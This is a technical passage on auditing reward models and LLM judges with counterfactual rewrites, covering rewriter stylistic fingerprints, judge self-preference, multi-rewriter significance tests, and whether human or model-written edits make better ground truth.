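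The notation $R(x, y(1))$ depends on the same assumption, because it has a single value only if every text that could count as the helpful version gets the same score. The variety of GPT-4o's unhelpful versions suggests that this is far from true. On this view, researchers should ask about correcting an error or adding a missing step instead of helpfulness, much as Hernán and Taubman would have them ask about lifestyle or soda consumption instead of obesity.

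An auditor can reply that changing several attributes together is often enough to find a fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed their pairs to human annotators as well as to reward models. If people prefer the specific answer and the reward model prefers the vague one, the reward model's preference is a problem whether it comes from the breadth, the labels or the missing detail. The auditor needs to separate these attributes only to claim that vagueness caused the preference.

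This defence is convincing for finding faults but weaker for predicting what training will do, because training may change only some of the attributes that the rewriter changed together. For example, longer answers gain 0.5 points from the reward model that gives 0.2 points per fact and subtracts 0.1 for every 60 words. A developer who saw only that gain might add a length penalty, and the chatbot could respond by leaving out facts that the reward model rightly rewarded. Similarly, a chatbot can become gloomier without saying anything false, so the 0.070 points lost by the answer about the degree are a poor guide to how strongly training would discourage gloom. But a chatbot can't become vaguer without losing detail, so there is no need to separate those two attributes when predicting the results of training.

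## When the rewriter and the reward model share a style

Some of the changes a rewriter makes depend on which language model it is. Each model has habits of wording and layout, called its stylistic fingerprint, and a program can recognise the model's text by them. If a reward model gives extra points for one model's habits, that model's rewrites gain points unrelated to the target attribute.

### Recognising a model by its text

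In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave five chatbots the same prompts and trained a classifier to tell which one had written each response. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The classifier was right on 97.1% of new responses, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Much of the fingerprint is in word choice. A classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy when the words of each response were put in random order. It reached 73.1% when every word was replaced by a placeholder, leaving only formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. The phrases most characteristic of Claude included "according to" and "based on". Those most characteristic of GPT-4o included "certainly", which it also used in the answer about seafood soup in the RATE data.

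Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini paraphrase all the responses. A classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the original author 91.4% of the time. GPT-4o mini's own habits can't have helped the classifier, because they were present in every paraphrase. So a rewrite keeps traces of the original author, but these are fairly harmless in an audit, since both versions in a pair come from the same response. The experiment didn't measure how much of its own style GPT-4o mini added, which matters more. A rewriter told to change only one thing presumably adds less of its style than it would show when answering from scratch.

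### Do reward models respond to fingerprints?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for this in five reward models. They took 4,800 responses by 24 language models to real users' prompts, and had ten language models calculate how predictable each response was. If $s_m(x,y)$ is the average log-probability per byte that model $m$ gives to response $y$, their measure of style is

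$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(x,y) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(x,y)$$

Subtracting the median over the other nine models removes most of what makes a text predictable for all of them, such as simple wording. A high value means the response is unusually predictable for model $m$ in particular. The rank correlations between this measure and the reward model's scores had an average size of only about 0.1, but some were much larger.

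| Reward model | Correlation with its own base model's style | Most favored style | Least favored style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.11 | Qwen2.5-7B, 0.27 | Gemma-2-9B, −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.19 | Qwen2.5-7B, 0.25 | Llama-2-7B, −0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.06 | Qwen2.5-7B, 0.24 | Llama-2-7B, −0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.05 | Qwen2.5-7B, 0.37 | Qwen2.5-0.5B, −0.20 |
| DeBERTa | Not tested | Qwen2.5-7B, 0.18 | Gemma-2-9B, −0.23 |

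All five reward models favored the style of Qwen2.5-7B, including two built on Llama. If these correlations were causal and roughly linear, making a text one standard deviation more like Qwen2.5-7B's would raise its score by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to create a false finding about almost any attribute. But responses that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's may be better answers, which would also explain why all five reward models agree. The measure also requires a model's word probabilities, so Fein and colleagues couldn't apply it to models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which supplied most of the rewriters in the studies discussed so far.

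Human ratings offer a partial check on quality. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores from five reward models with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The scores mostly followed the ratings, but some chatbots scored far higher than their ratings justified. The worst case was a version of Gemma 2 9B that had been trained further on preference data. If people had liked it and GPT-4o mini equally, mismatches of the size found would mean that the reward models gave the Gemma version a 58% to 82% chance of winning, with FsfairX, one of the reward models in the RATE experiments, at 78%. The overvalued chatbots had all gone through preference training, so they may have learned to produce what reward models score highly. Whatever the cause, using one of them as the rewriter in an audit would be a problem, because the reward model could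 overvalue its rewrites too.

A reward model could learn such preferences from its training pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained copies of a small reward model on 25 different subsets of PRISM, a dataset in which people rated responses from 21 language models. One of the strongest predictors of whether the reward models ranked a pair correctly was which language models had written the two responses, although the reward models were given only the text. The reward models favored the writing of certain language models, often the ones people also preferred. This usually led to the correct ranking, but on new pairs it failed when a usually weaker model had written the better response. These results are associations, and they come from reward models with one billion parameters, though a check with three billion gave similar results.

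A reward model can also inherit preferences from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. The difference also persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data.

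This is good evidence that reward models inherit preferences, but it comes from one-word answers about values, which are very different from prose style. If reward models also inherited a preference for their base model's style, the second column of the table above should contain the largest numbers. But the numbers in that column range from −0.05 to 0.19, and every reward model favors Qwen2.5-7B's style more than its own base model's.

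### Self-preference in LLM judges

An LLM judge can also write responses, so researchers can test directly whether it prefers its own. Several studies from 2024, reviewed by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) in *Who Judges Matters*, found that some judges do. One of these studies, by Wataoka and colleagues, linked the preference to familiarity, meaning that judges favor text they can easily predict.

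Later work has mostly tried to measure judges' preference for their own answers properly, because a judge that prefers its own answers may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that judges also make more mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves. It therefore compares a judge's support for its own wrong answers with its support for wrong answers from an equally capable model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the ranks outside judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did, even without names on the answers. Showing the names reduced the effect by about 8%.

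Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of generated text. Without labels saying whose selections they were, self-preference disappeared, and judges slightly favored selections that weren't their own. So when judges don't know who wrote an answer, self-preference probably depends on something in the text, which could be style or content.

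Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family, without letting any judge score its own output. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared responses from all four. For each family, they measured how much more support its responses got from its own judge than from the other judges. This lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Measuring whether a judge supports its own family more than other families confuses bias with quality. On that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi looked unbiased.

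Familiarity seems to explain much of this, though perhaps not all. Judges gave each word fragment about twice the probability in their own family's responses as in other responses, and accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. But in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favored their own output when the researchers compared only texts that were similarly easy to predict, clearly on coding tasks but barely on health questions.

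Family preference could affect the bias search by Wang and colleagues, who used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and Claude Haiku 4.5 as one of the rewriters. An attribute counts as a bias only if the judge prefers the version without it, usually the unedited original. Suppose the judge would choose the version with the attribute 46% of the time, but a shared style raises that to 52%. The search would then miss a real bias. An error in this direction wouldn't produce false positives.

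### When the fingerprint biases the estimate

Suppose that formality is the target attribute and adds 0.5 points to every response. People wrote the originals, so these have none of the rewriter's fingerprint. Let $a_1$ be the amount of fingerprint in a formal rewrite and $a_0$ the amount in a casual one, and let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the points that the reward model gives per unit of fingerprint in formal and casual text. A single rewrite then overstates the ATU by $a_1c_1$ and understates the ATT by $a_0c_0$. If both passes leave the same amount of fingerprint, double rewriting is off by

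$$a_1c_1 - a_0c_0$$

| | $a_1$, $a_0$ | $c_1$, $c_0$ | Single rewrite, ATU | Single rewrite, ATT | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bonus | 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Formal rewrites carry more fingerprint | 1, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The bonus depends on formality | 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the first row, every rewrite gains 0.4 points. This makes both single-rewrite estimates wrong, but the double-rewrite estimate is still correct. Single-rewrite estimates would also be correct if the rewriter had written the originals, because the originals would already have the extra 0.4 points.

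In the second row, the side effects differ between the two directions, which violates a premise of double rewriting. This could easily happen with formality. The language models in van Nuenen's study removed contractions and chose longer words without being asked. An instruction to be casual works against these tendencies, so a casual rewrite may sound less like the model that wrote it than a formal rewrite would.

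In the third row, both rewrites have the same amount of fingerprint, but the reward model gives more points for it in formal text. Perhaps polished phrases suit a formal answer and sound odd in a casual one. The estimate of 0.8 is then correct for text that already has the rewriter's style, but wrong for the human-written originals. The second and third rows have identical scores, so an auditor has to examine the texts to tell the two cases apart.

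The numbers in this table are invented because none of the studies cited here measured how much fingerprint a targeted rewrite leaves in each arm and how many points a reward model gives for it. Sun and colleagues measured fingerprints but didn't use reward models, and Fein and colleagues measured how scores vary with style in ordinary responses.

### Looking for the fingerprint in the rewrites

An auditor could estimate $a_1$ and $a_0$ with a classifier like Sun and colleagues', trained to distinguish the rewriter's text from other text and then applied separately to the formal and casual rewrites. If it attributed 90% of the formal rewrites and 50% of the casual ones to the rewriter, the second row of the table would be a serious worry. The training data would need both formal and casual text from every source, or the classifier might treat formality itself as a sign of the rewriter.

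More simply, an auditor could count each chatbot's characteristic phrases in each arm. Sun and colleagues also trained a basic classifier on single words and pairs of words. The classifier identified the right chatbot 85.5% of the time and gave a list of each chatbot's most telling phrases. To estimate $c_1$ and $c_0$, the auditor could add the same phrases to formal and casual texts written by people and measure how much the scores change.

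### Choosing and crossing rewriters

It is sensible to keep the rewriter out of the set of models under evaluation. An auditor would then avoid using Claude to test a Claude judge, or Llama to test a reward model built on Llama. This precaution is well supported for judges, given the family preferences that Awuni and colleagues found, but it is less reliable for reward models. By Fein and colleagues' figures, an auditor of Skywork-Llama-8B who replaced a Llama 3.1 rewriter with Qwen2.5-7B would move to a style that the reward model favors even more.

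Crossing several rewriters with several reward models gives more information. The table shows invented estimates of one attribute's effect, in standard deviations.

| | Rewriter from family A | Rewriter from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on A | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Reward model built on B | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The two rewriters' estimates in the first row differ by 0.35, but some of that may arise because rewriter A makes stronger edits. Comparing across rewriters is the mistake that made Qwen look more biased than Yi. It is better to compare the reward models using the same rewriter. The reward model built on A gives a larger estimate with both rewriters, so it probably responds more to the attribute. But its estimate is larger by 0.15 with rewriter B and by 0.45 with rewriter A. The extra 0.30 is the sum of the two family bonuses, or 0.15 each if they are equal.

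This comparison can detect a style only if some reward models favor it more than others do. If all of them favor the same rewriter's style, as all five favored Qwen2.5-7B's, every number in that rewriter's column goes up. A rewriter that makes stronger edits would produce the same pattern.

### Requiring two rewriters to agree

Wang and colleagues used three rewriters with one reward model. To save money, they searched for candidate biases with GPT-5 mini alone, then checked the remaining candidates with all three. At first they averaged the results across rewriters, which can hide disagreement between them. For vocabulary from cognitive psychology, the average is 0.96, although two of the three estimates are below 0.5.

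For the final results they therefore used a partial conjunction test, which asks whether at least two of the three rewriters show an effect. Each rewriter's results give a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no effect. With the three p-values in order from smallest to largest, the combined value is

$$p_{\text{pc}} = 2\,p_{(2)}$$

where $p_{(2)}$ is the second smallest. To see why doubling is enough, suppose that only one rewriter produces a real effect. Its p-value may be tiny, but the second-smallest value then depends on the other two rewriters, which produce none. The chance that at least one of those two falls below a threshold $t$ is at most $2t$. This holds even if the rewriters' results are correlated, as they are here.

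If the p-values are 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.3, the combined value is 0.0002. Wang and colleagues then multiply this by 17, the number of attributes they tested, which gives 0.0034. This is below their threshold of 0.01, so the attribute passes. If the middle value were 0.02, the combined value would be 0.04 and the attribute would fail, however small the first value was. Ten of the 17 attributes passed for both the reward model and the judge.

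The test protects against one unusual rewriter, but not against a bonus that all three receive. If rewriting alone adds 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 points with the three rewriters, an attribute with no effect will pass the test, given enough data. Wang and colleagues' formatting results suggest that any such bonus is small for their reward model. On the broad mixture of prompts, adding lists changed the score by only 0.02 points, so if rewriting added 0.5 points, the lists themselves must have lowered the score by nearly the same amount. Their formatting instructions were unusually strict, though, and looser edits leave more room for the rewriter's own style to affect the score.

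### What agreement leaves open

Rewriters from different companies are less independent than they look, because chatbots that are easy to tell apart can still have a great deal in common. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. In another test, a classifier trained without Grok's responses labeled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT's. Classifiers trained without Claude's or Gemini's responses also tended to label those as ChatGPT's.

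Write the bias from rewriter $r$ as $s + u_r$, where $s$ is the part that all the rewriters share and $u_r$ is particular to one of them. Averaging over $k$ rewriters gives

$$s + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k} u_r$$

Averaging over more rewriters shrinks the second term but doesn't change $s$. If three rewriters have biases of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, their estimates agree closely, but the average is still wrong by 0.20. The spread between the estimates measures only how much the individual parts vary.

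To estimate $s$, an auditor needs edits that don't come from a language model. People could edit a random subset of the responses, perhaps 200, and the auditor could compare the effects of the human and rewriter edits on that subset. If the human edits gave an effect of 0.5 and the rewriters' edits gave 0.8, the difference of 0.3 would be due to the rewriters. Some of it might come from a different interpretation of the attribute rather than from style, since people asked to make an answer formal may make it less formal than a language model would. The editors would also have to work without a chatbot, or their edits would reintroduce a language model's style.

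## Human-written and model-written counterfactuals as ground truth

An auditor who checks a rewriter against human editors assumes that the human edits are closer to perfect counterfactuals than the rewriter's. Researchers who study text classifiers have assumed this since 2019, but a 2026 benchmark paper rejects it. The dispute matters for reward models because the perfect counterfactual of a real response is unknown, so any check on a rewriter needs a substitute for it.

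### Film reviews edited by people

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 film reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes, much the same instruction GPT-4o later received in the RATE experiments. Two workers edited each review. The researchers inspected every edit, rejected about 2%, and kept 2,440 reviews with at least one usable edit.

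The edits were intended as training data, because a classifier that learns from ordinary reviews also learns accidental patterns, such as which genres tend to get good reviews. One small neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of new originals but only 55.7% of edited reviews. Training on both originals and edits raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%.

One human editor turned one of the "worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. When GPT-4o made a similar review positive, it left the rating at 2. The human version makes more sense, but it changes the rating as well as the sentiment. Another editor kept the words "deep" and "realistic" but put them in quotation marks and added "who are they kidding?" A reward model might not detect sarcasm that a person would notice.

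Two people who edited the same review often changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues divided the number of positions both editors changed by the number at least one changed. This overlap was 42% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and 16% for the longest reviews, which had just over 300. A long text therefore has many possible human counterfactuals, and many chatbot responses are at least as long as the longest of these reviews. The overlap doesn't measure the quality of the edits, since two different edits can both be good.

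### CEBaB and the effect on a single text

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB to measure the effects of changing one aspect of a review. They started with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote these as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different and everything else the same. Some edits had to make the aspect positive or negative, and others had to remove the reviewer's opinion of it. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five workers labeled the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended one.

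The paper illustrates the design with a toy review:

| Text | Change | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | None (original) | 4 |
| Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | Food becomes negative | 2 |
| Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | Service becomes positive | 5 |
| Excellent lobster and decor. | Service no longer mentioned | 5 |

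The central quantity is the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. It compares a classifier's output for a real review with its expected output for what the same diner would have written after the same visit if one aspect had been different. That expectation is unobservable, so a human edit takes its place. If $f$ is the classifier, and $x^{c}$ and $x^{c'}$ are two versions of a review in which the aspect has the values $c$ and $c'$, the estimate is

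$$\widehat{\text{ICaCE}}_f(x^{c}, x^{c'}) = f(x^{c'}) - f(x^{c})$$

A classifier returns a probability for each rating, so this is a list of differences. A reward model returns only one number, so the list reduces to the effect $\tau$ on a single response, with a human edit in place of the perfect counterfactual.

An explanation method $\mathcal{E}$ tries to predict this effect without seeing the human edit. Its error is the average distance between its predictions and the effects measured with the human edits in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

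$$\text{ICaCE-Error} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x^{c},\,x^{c'}) \in \mathcal{D}} \text{Dist}\Big(\widehat{\text{ICaCE}}_f(x^{c}, x^{c'}),\; \mathcal{E}_f(x^{c}, c')\Big)$$

For example, suppose a classifier gives the lobster review probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for negative, neutral and positive. With a friendly waiter, the probabilities become 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The ICaCE is then (−0.2, −0.2, +0.4). Abraham and colleagues use three distances, which treat mistakes differently:

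| Predicted effect | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| (+0.2, +0.2, −0.4) | 0.98 | 2 | 0 |

The first prediction has the right direction but is half as large as it should be, and the second is the right size but has the wrong direction. Cosine distance measures only direction. For a reward model, the Euclidean distance is the error in points.

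Most of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested look for an aspect in the classifier's internal state and remove it or measure its influence. A simple baseline did better than almost all of them. It picks a different real review whose predicted labels match those of the desired counterfactual. For the lobster review with a friendly waiter, it might pick one that praises the pizza, service and atmosphere somewhere else. When the classifier was BERT, a small language model, the baseline was best on size, but a regression on the four aspects had a lower Euclidean error (0.74 against the baseline's 0.81) and another method was marginally better on direction.

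The baseline probably works because four aspects account for much of a restaurant's rating. Matching on them removes most of the confounding, and averaging can deal with the rest. There is no such short list of aspects for chatbot responses, so matching's success on CEBaB is little help to someone auditing a reward model.

Changing the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's by 1.90. The same change in service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42 stars. On these figures, BERT gives service about 45% more weight than people do, although Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned. An auditor would similarly want to know whether a reward model gives length or flattery more weight than people do.

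But ICaCE-Error isn't the right measure for choosing a rewriter to estimate an average effect. Suppose one rewriter's estimates of the effect are 0.3 points too high for half of the responses and 0.3 too low for the rest, while another's are always 0.1 too high. The first has an ICaCE-Error of 0.3 and the second 0.1, but only the first gets the average right. Abraham and colleagues also define an error for the average effect but don't evaluate any methods with it.

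### Language models measured against human editors

Editing with a language model did far better on this benchmark. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT make the same changes as CEBaB's workers and compared the effects with those from the human edits, in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*. They also trained a new matching method, which learns to find existing reviews that resemble the counterfactual. The table gives the average error over three distances, five classifiers and 24 kinds of change.

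| Source of the counterfactual | One counterfactual | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The new matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Any review with the desired value of the aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Matching was up to 1,000 times faster than generating counterfactuals, but Gat and colleagues concluded that generated counterfactuals were the best explanations available for classifiers whose workings are hidden.

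Averaging ten versions of each edit hardly reduced ChatGPT's error, so random variation between its edits explains little of it. The rest must come from patterns its edits share or from the single human edit used in each comparison, and the benchmark can't separate the two.

T5 is much smaller than ChatGPT and surely worse at writing, but it was trained on edits by CEBaB's workers. It most likely led because its edits were more like theirs.

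Gat and colleagues also set out what a rewriter should hold constant. It should hold confounders constant, but should hold mediators (features that the attribute itself affects) constant only when the researcher wants the direct effect. In their example, a patient writes to a doctor about a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their diagram, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, and a bad cough can cause a sore throat. To find the total effect of a milder cough on an automated diagnosis, the rewriter must leave the loss of taste unchanged but may let the sore throat improve.

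GPT-4 handled the direct version well. When told that the cough could affect the throat, it made the sore throat clearly milder in one rewrite but barely changed it in the other. An average over many such rewrites depends on how often GPT-4 makes the sore throat milder along with the cough, which may not match how often that happens in patients. Audits of reward models usually avoid this problem by instructing the model to change nothing else, which limits the rewrite to the direct effect.

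The paper also includes a proof that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank two effects correctly, provided the approximations give the right prediction on average. Systematic rewrite errors break that condition. Suppose lists are really worth 0.5 points and bold text 0.4. If the rewriter also adds 0.2 points' worth of polish whenever it adds bold text, bold text will appear to be worth 0.6 points, more than lists.

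To test their conclusions on other data, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 write the ground truth by editing tweets about political topics to change the writer's apparent age, gender or job. ChatGPT's edits again beat the best matching method, with an average error of 0.39 compared with 0.59. But OpenAI made both models, and they may share habits. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 had to make a teenage girl's tweet sound as if she were a farmer, without changing her apparent age or gender. It replaced the opening "OMG, like" with "Gosh", which removed some of the teenage voice. A rewriter that made the same mistake would score well against this ground truth.

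### Ground truth from an invented causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, produced counterfactuals without editing existing texts. They wrote equations that determine a person's attributes and had GPT-4o write a text from those attributes. To make each counterfactual, they changed one attribute, recalculated everything that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again. The texts are interviews with nurses, forum posts about symptoms and personal statements by job applicants, and average between 310 and 351 words.

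For the nurses, this equation determines the department:

$$D = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

The result can't go below 0 or above 3, where 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry. $G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $R$ codes race, with 0 for African Americans, and $\varepsilon$ is a random number. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.8$ for an African American man. Then $D$ is 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. Changing him to a woman with the same $\varepsilon$ gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, so she works in intensive care. One of the printed pairs shows this change.

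GPT-4o writes both texts from the same outline and background facts, and it always picks its most probable next word. Any difference between the texts therefore comes from the change in the attribute, including the effects of that change on other attributes. In this invented world, the second text is the correct counterfactual by definition. Toker and colleagues still call it "silver" rather than gold because the world and its texts are synthetic.

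On this benchmark, the order of the methods reversed:

| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by a language model | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Matching on attribute labels | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Best matching method tested | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The columns come from different tasks and models, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Toker and colleagues also tested whether each method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a given text. Edits by the language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with the ground truth 49% of the time, which is about chance. The best matching method reached 74%.

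They explain the reversal by saying that people and language models both make a few small changes to the text when asked for a counterfactual. On their account, a benchmark of human edits tests "how well models mimic human editing" and not whether the models get causal effects right. T5's lead over ChatGPT fits this account. Two of them helped write the older work, Calderon the 2023 paper and Roi Reichart both that paper and CEBaB.

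But Gemini could not have predicted that changing this nurse's gender should move her to intensive care, because the move follows from a made-up equation. Matching methods had an advantage because they choose from texts produced by the same equations. A careful human editor who changed only the nurse's gender would have left her in psychiatry, and LIBERTy would have counted that as an error, even though an auditor who wants the direct effect of gender would prefer the editor's version. LIBERTy therefore shows that language models are bad at predicting the consequences of a change in an unfamiliar causal system, but it provides little evidence about whether they can change one attribute and leave the rest alone.

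More detailed instructions helped only slightly. On the personal statements, a plain request to change the attribute gave an error of 0.59. Telling Gemini to hold every other attribute fixed gave 0.54, the lowest of the four prompts tried. The paper's text names a different prompt as the best and uses it for the main results. That prompt, which mentions mediators and fixes only confounders, had an error of 0.57. The choice of prompt can't explain why matching did better, with an error of 0.35 on the personal statements, though for a slightly different set of classifiers.

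The texts also have flaws. The male nurse in the printed pair is called James, but his female counterpart has no name, so a classifier that responds to names would seem to respond to gender. Annotators rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as an original and its counterfactual. In the personal statements, however, they could find or infer only 84.7% of the attribute values that GPT-4o was supposed to include. When a text doesn't show the changed attribute, the "true" effect is too small.

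### Where human edits go wrong

CEBaB's human edits also make off-target changes. A random sample printed by Abraham and colleagues includes a pair that should differ only in whether the review expresses a negative opinion of the ambiance. The first version says "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the second says "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Their ratings are 1 star and 5 stars, a difference of 4 stars, whereas the average effect of this kind of change is 0.91 stars. The labels don't reveal the problem, because most workers agreed that the second version expresses no opinion of the ambiance.

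Another worker, asked to make a remark about a "HOTEL restaurant" negative about noise, replaced the complaint about hotels with one that it was "extremely loud". In a third pair, one version calls a restaurant "quiet" and the other "quite", so one of the editors must have introduced or corrected a typo. People do both when they edit, while language models mostly correct typos.

The size of the edits isn't good evidence of unnecessary changes. Abraham and colleagues measured edit distance as the number of characters changed divided by the length of the longer text, and found that the distances peaked near 0.28 and 0.77. Many workers therefore changed most of a review, but some goals require that. Removing all mention of the food from "I liked the restaurant a lot and loved the meal. Found the chicken great!" gives a distance of about 0.6 even if nothing else changes.

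A second version exists for 176 of the edits, with the same original and the same goal. The majority ratings of the two versions usually differ by no more than one star. Abraham and colleagues consider this difference a minor problem, and it is minor in an average over thousands of reviews. But for a single review, a one-star difference is as large as the average effect of changing the service from bad to good.

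People may also change too little. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) notes that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only some of the features that make up an attribute. If an editor makes an answer more formal by expanding its contractions but leaves the slang, formality will seem to matter less to the reward model than it does. *CORE* (2022) offers some evidence of such shortcuts, reporting that editors relied less on devices such as negation and antonyms after seeing related sentences from other texts.

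The strongest argument for human edits is that they don't have a language model's recognisable style. Individual editors also seem hard to recognise. Abraham and colleagues trained a small language model to identify which of ten workers had written a text, and it was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish five chatbots, and it was right 97.1% of the time. This comparison makes the human editors look harder to tell apart than they are, because the reviews are short, the training set was small and much of the wording came from the original reviewer. It also can't reveal habits that all the editors share, such as frequent use of "not".

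### Comparisons of human and model edits

Researchers have compared human-written and model-written edits directly, but usually as training data. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) found that human-written edits were better for training harmful language detectors, but *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) found that looser, model-written counterfactuals sometimes improved sentiment classifiers more than human-written ones did. Neither result shows which kind is more accurate, because a varied set of edits with many off-target changes could be excellent training data but a poor basis for measuring an effect.

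*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats human editing as the target. It had people rate edits for fluency, similarity in meaning to the original and how closely they followed human editing patterns. The worst edits duplicated words or replaced a statement with something unrelated. Such ratings can catch bad edits, but an edit that looks entirely human can still raise a reward model's score for the wrong reason.

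For long texts, it may be more practical to have people check edits than write them. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a language model planted flaws in the logic of whole research papers. Annotators saw the edits highlighted and judged whether each one affected the paper's soundness, was plausible and was minimal. These checks still required judgement, and annotators disagreed about 40% of the edits to conclusions and 33% of those to findings, partly because it was unclear whether adding a word like "significant" made a statistical claim.

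### Human-edited responses from chatbots

Restaurant reviews are very different from the text reward models usually score, but two collections of human edits are closer to it. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators edited 14,461 language model responses, which averaged about 1,640 characters. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had improved, and trained reward models on 1,000 of them.

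Neither collection isolates a single attribute. The writers in the second tried to improve the whole paragraph. The HelpSteer3 editors followed written feedback from other annotators, with an average of 2.3 pieces per edit, each up to ten sentences long. A researcher could look for edits with a single purpose, such as adding comments to code, but there may not be many.

In HelpSteer3, many human editors at first ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while later edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by 33. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that editors find it easier to delete text than to write it. If a reward model favors length, these deletions would lower the scores of human edits, whichever attribute the edits were meant to change.

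The data could still help measure how a rewriter's own style affects scores. An auditor could give the rewriter the same responses and feedback that the human editors received, then compare the reward model's scores for the two sets of edits. A higher average for the rewriter would suggest that the reward model favors the rewriter's style, although the rewriter might simply have followed the feedback better.

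### Choosing a standard

The available standards answer different questions, so an auditor may need more than one.

| Standard | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human edits | Whether an effect depends on a language model having written the rewrite | Habits that human editors share |
| Edits by another language model | Whether an effect depends on one particular rewriter | Habits that language models share |
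| A specified causal model, as in LIBERTy | Whether a method captures effects that spread to other attributes | Whether a rewriter can change one attribute alone in a real text |
| A bonus planted in the reward model | Whether a method recovers the right number of points | Attributes that a program can't detect |

Human edits are the best of these for exposing a rewriter's style, but calling them ground truth goes too far. Let $b_r$ be the rewriter's average error in points and $b_h$ the human editors' average error. Scoring both sets of edits reveals only the difference

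$$b_r - b_h$$

If the rewriter's polish raises the score by 0.3 points and the editors' typos lower it by 0.1, the difference is 0.4, which overstates the rewriter's error by a third. Having two people edit each response shows how much human edits vary, but it doesn't reveal $b_h$, because both people may make typos equally often. Proofreading the human edits would remove the typos, and checking their lengths would show whether the editors tend to delete text.

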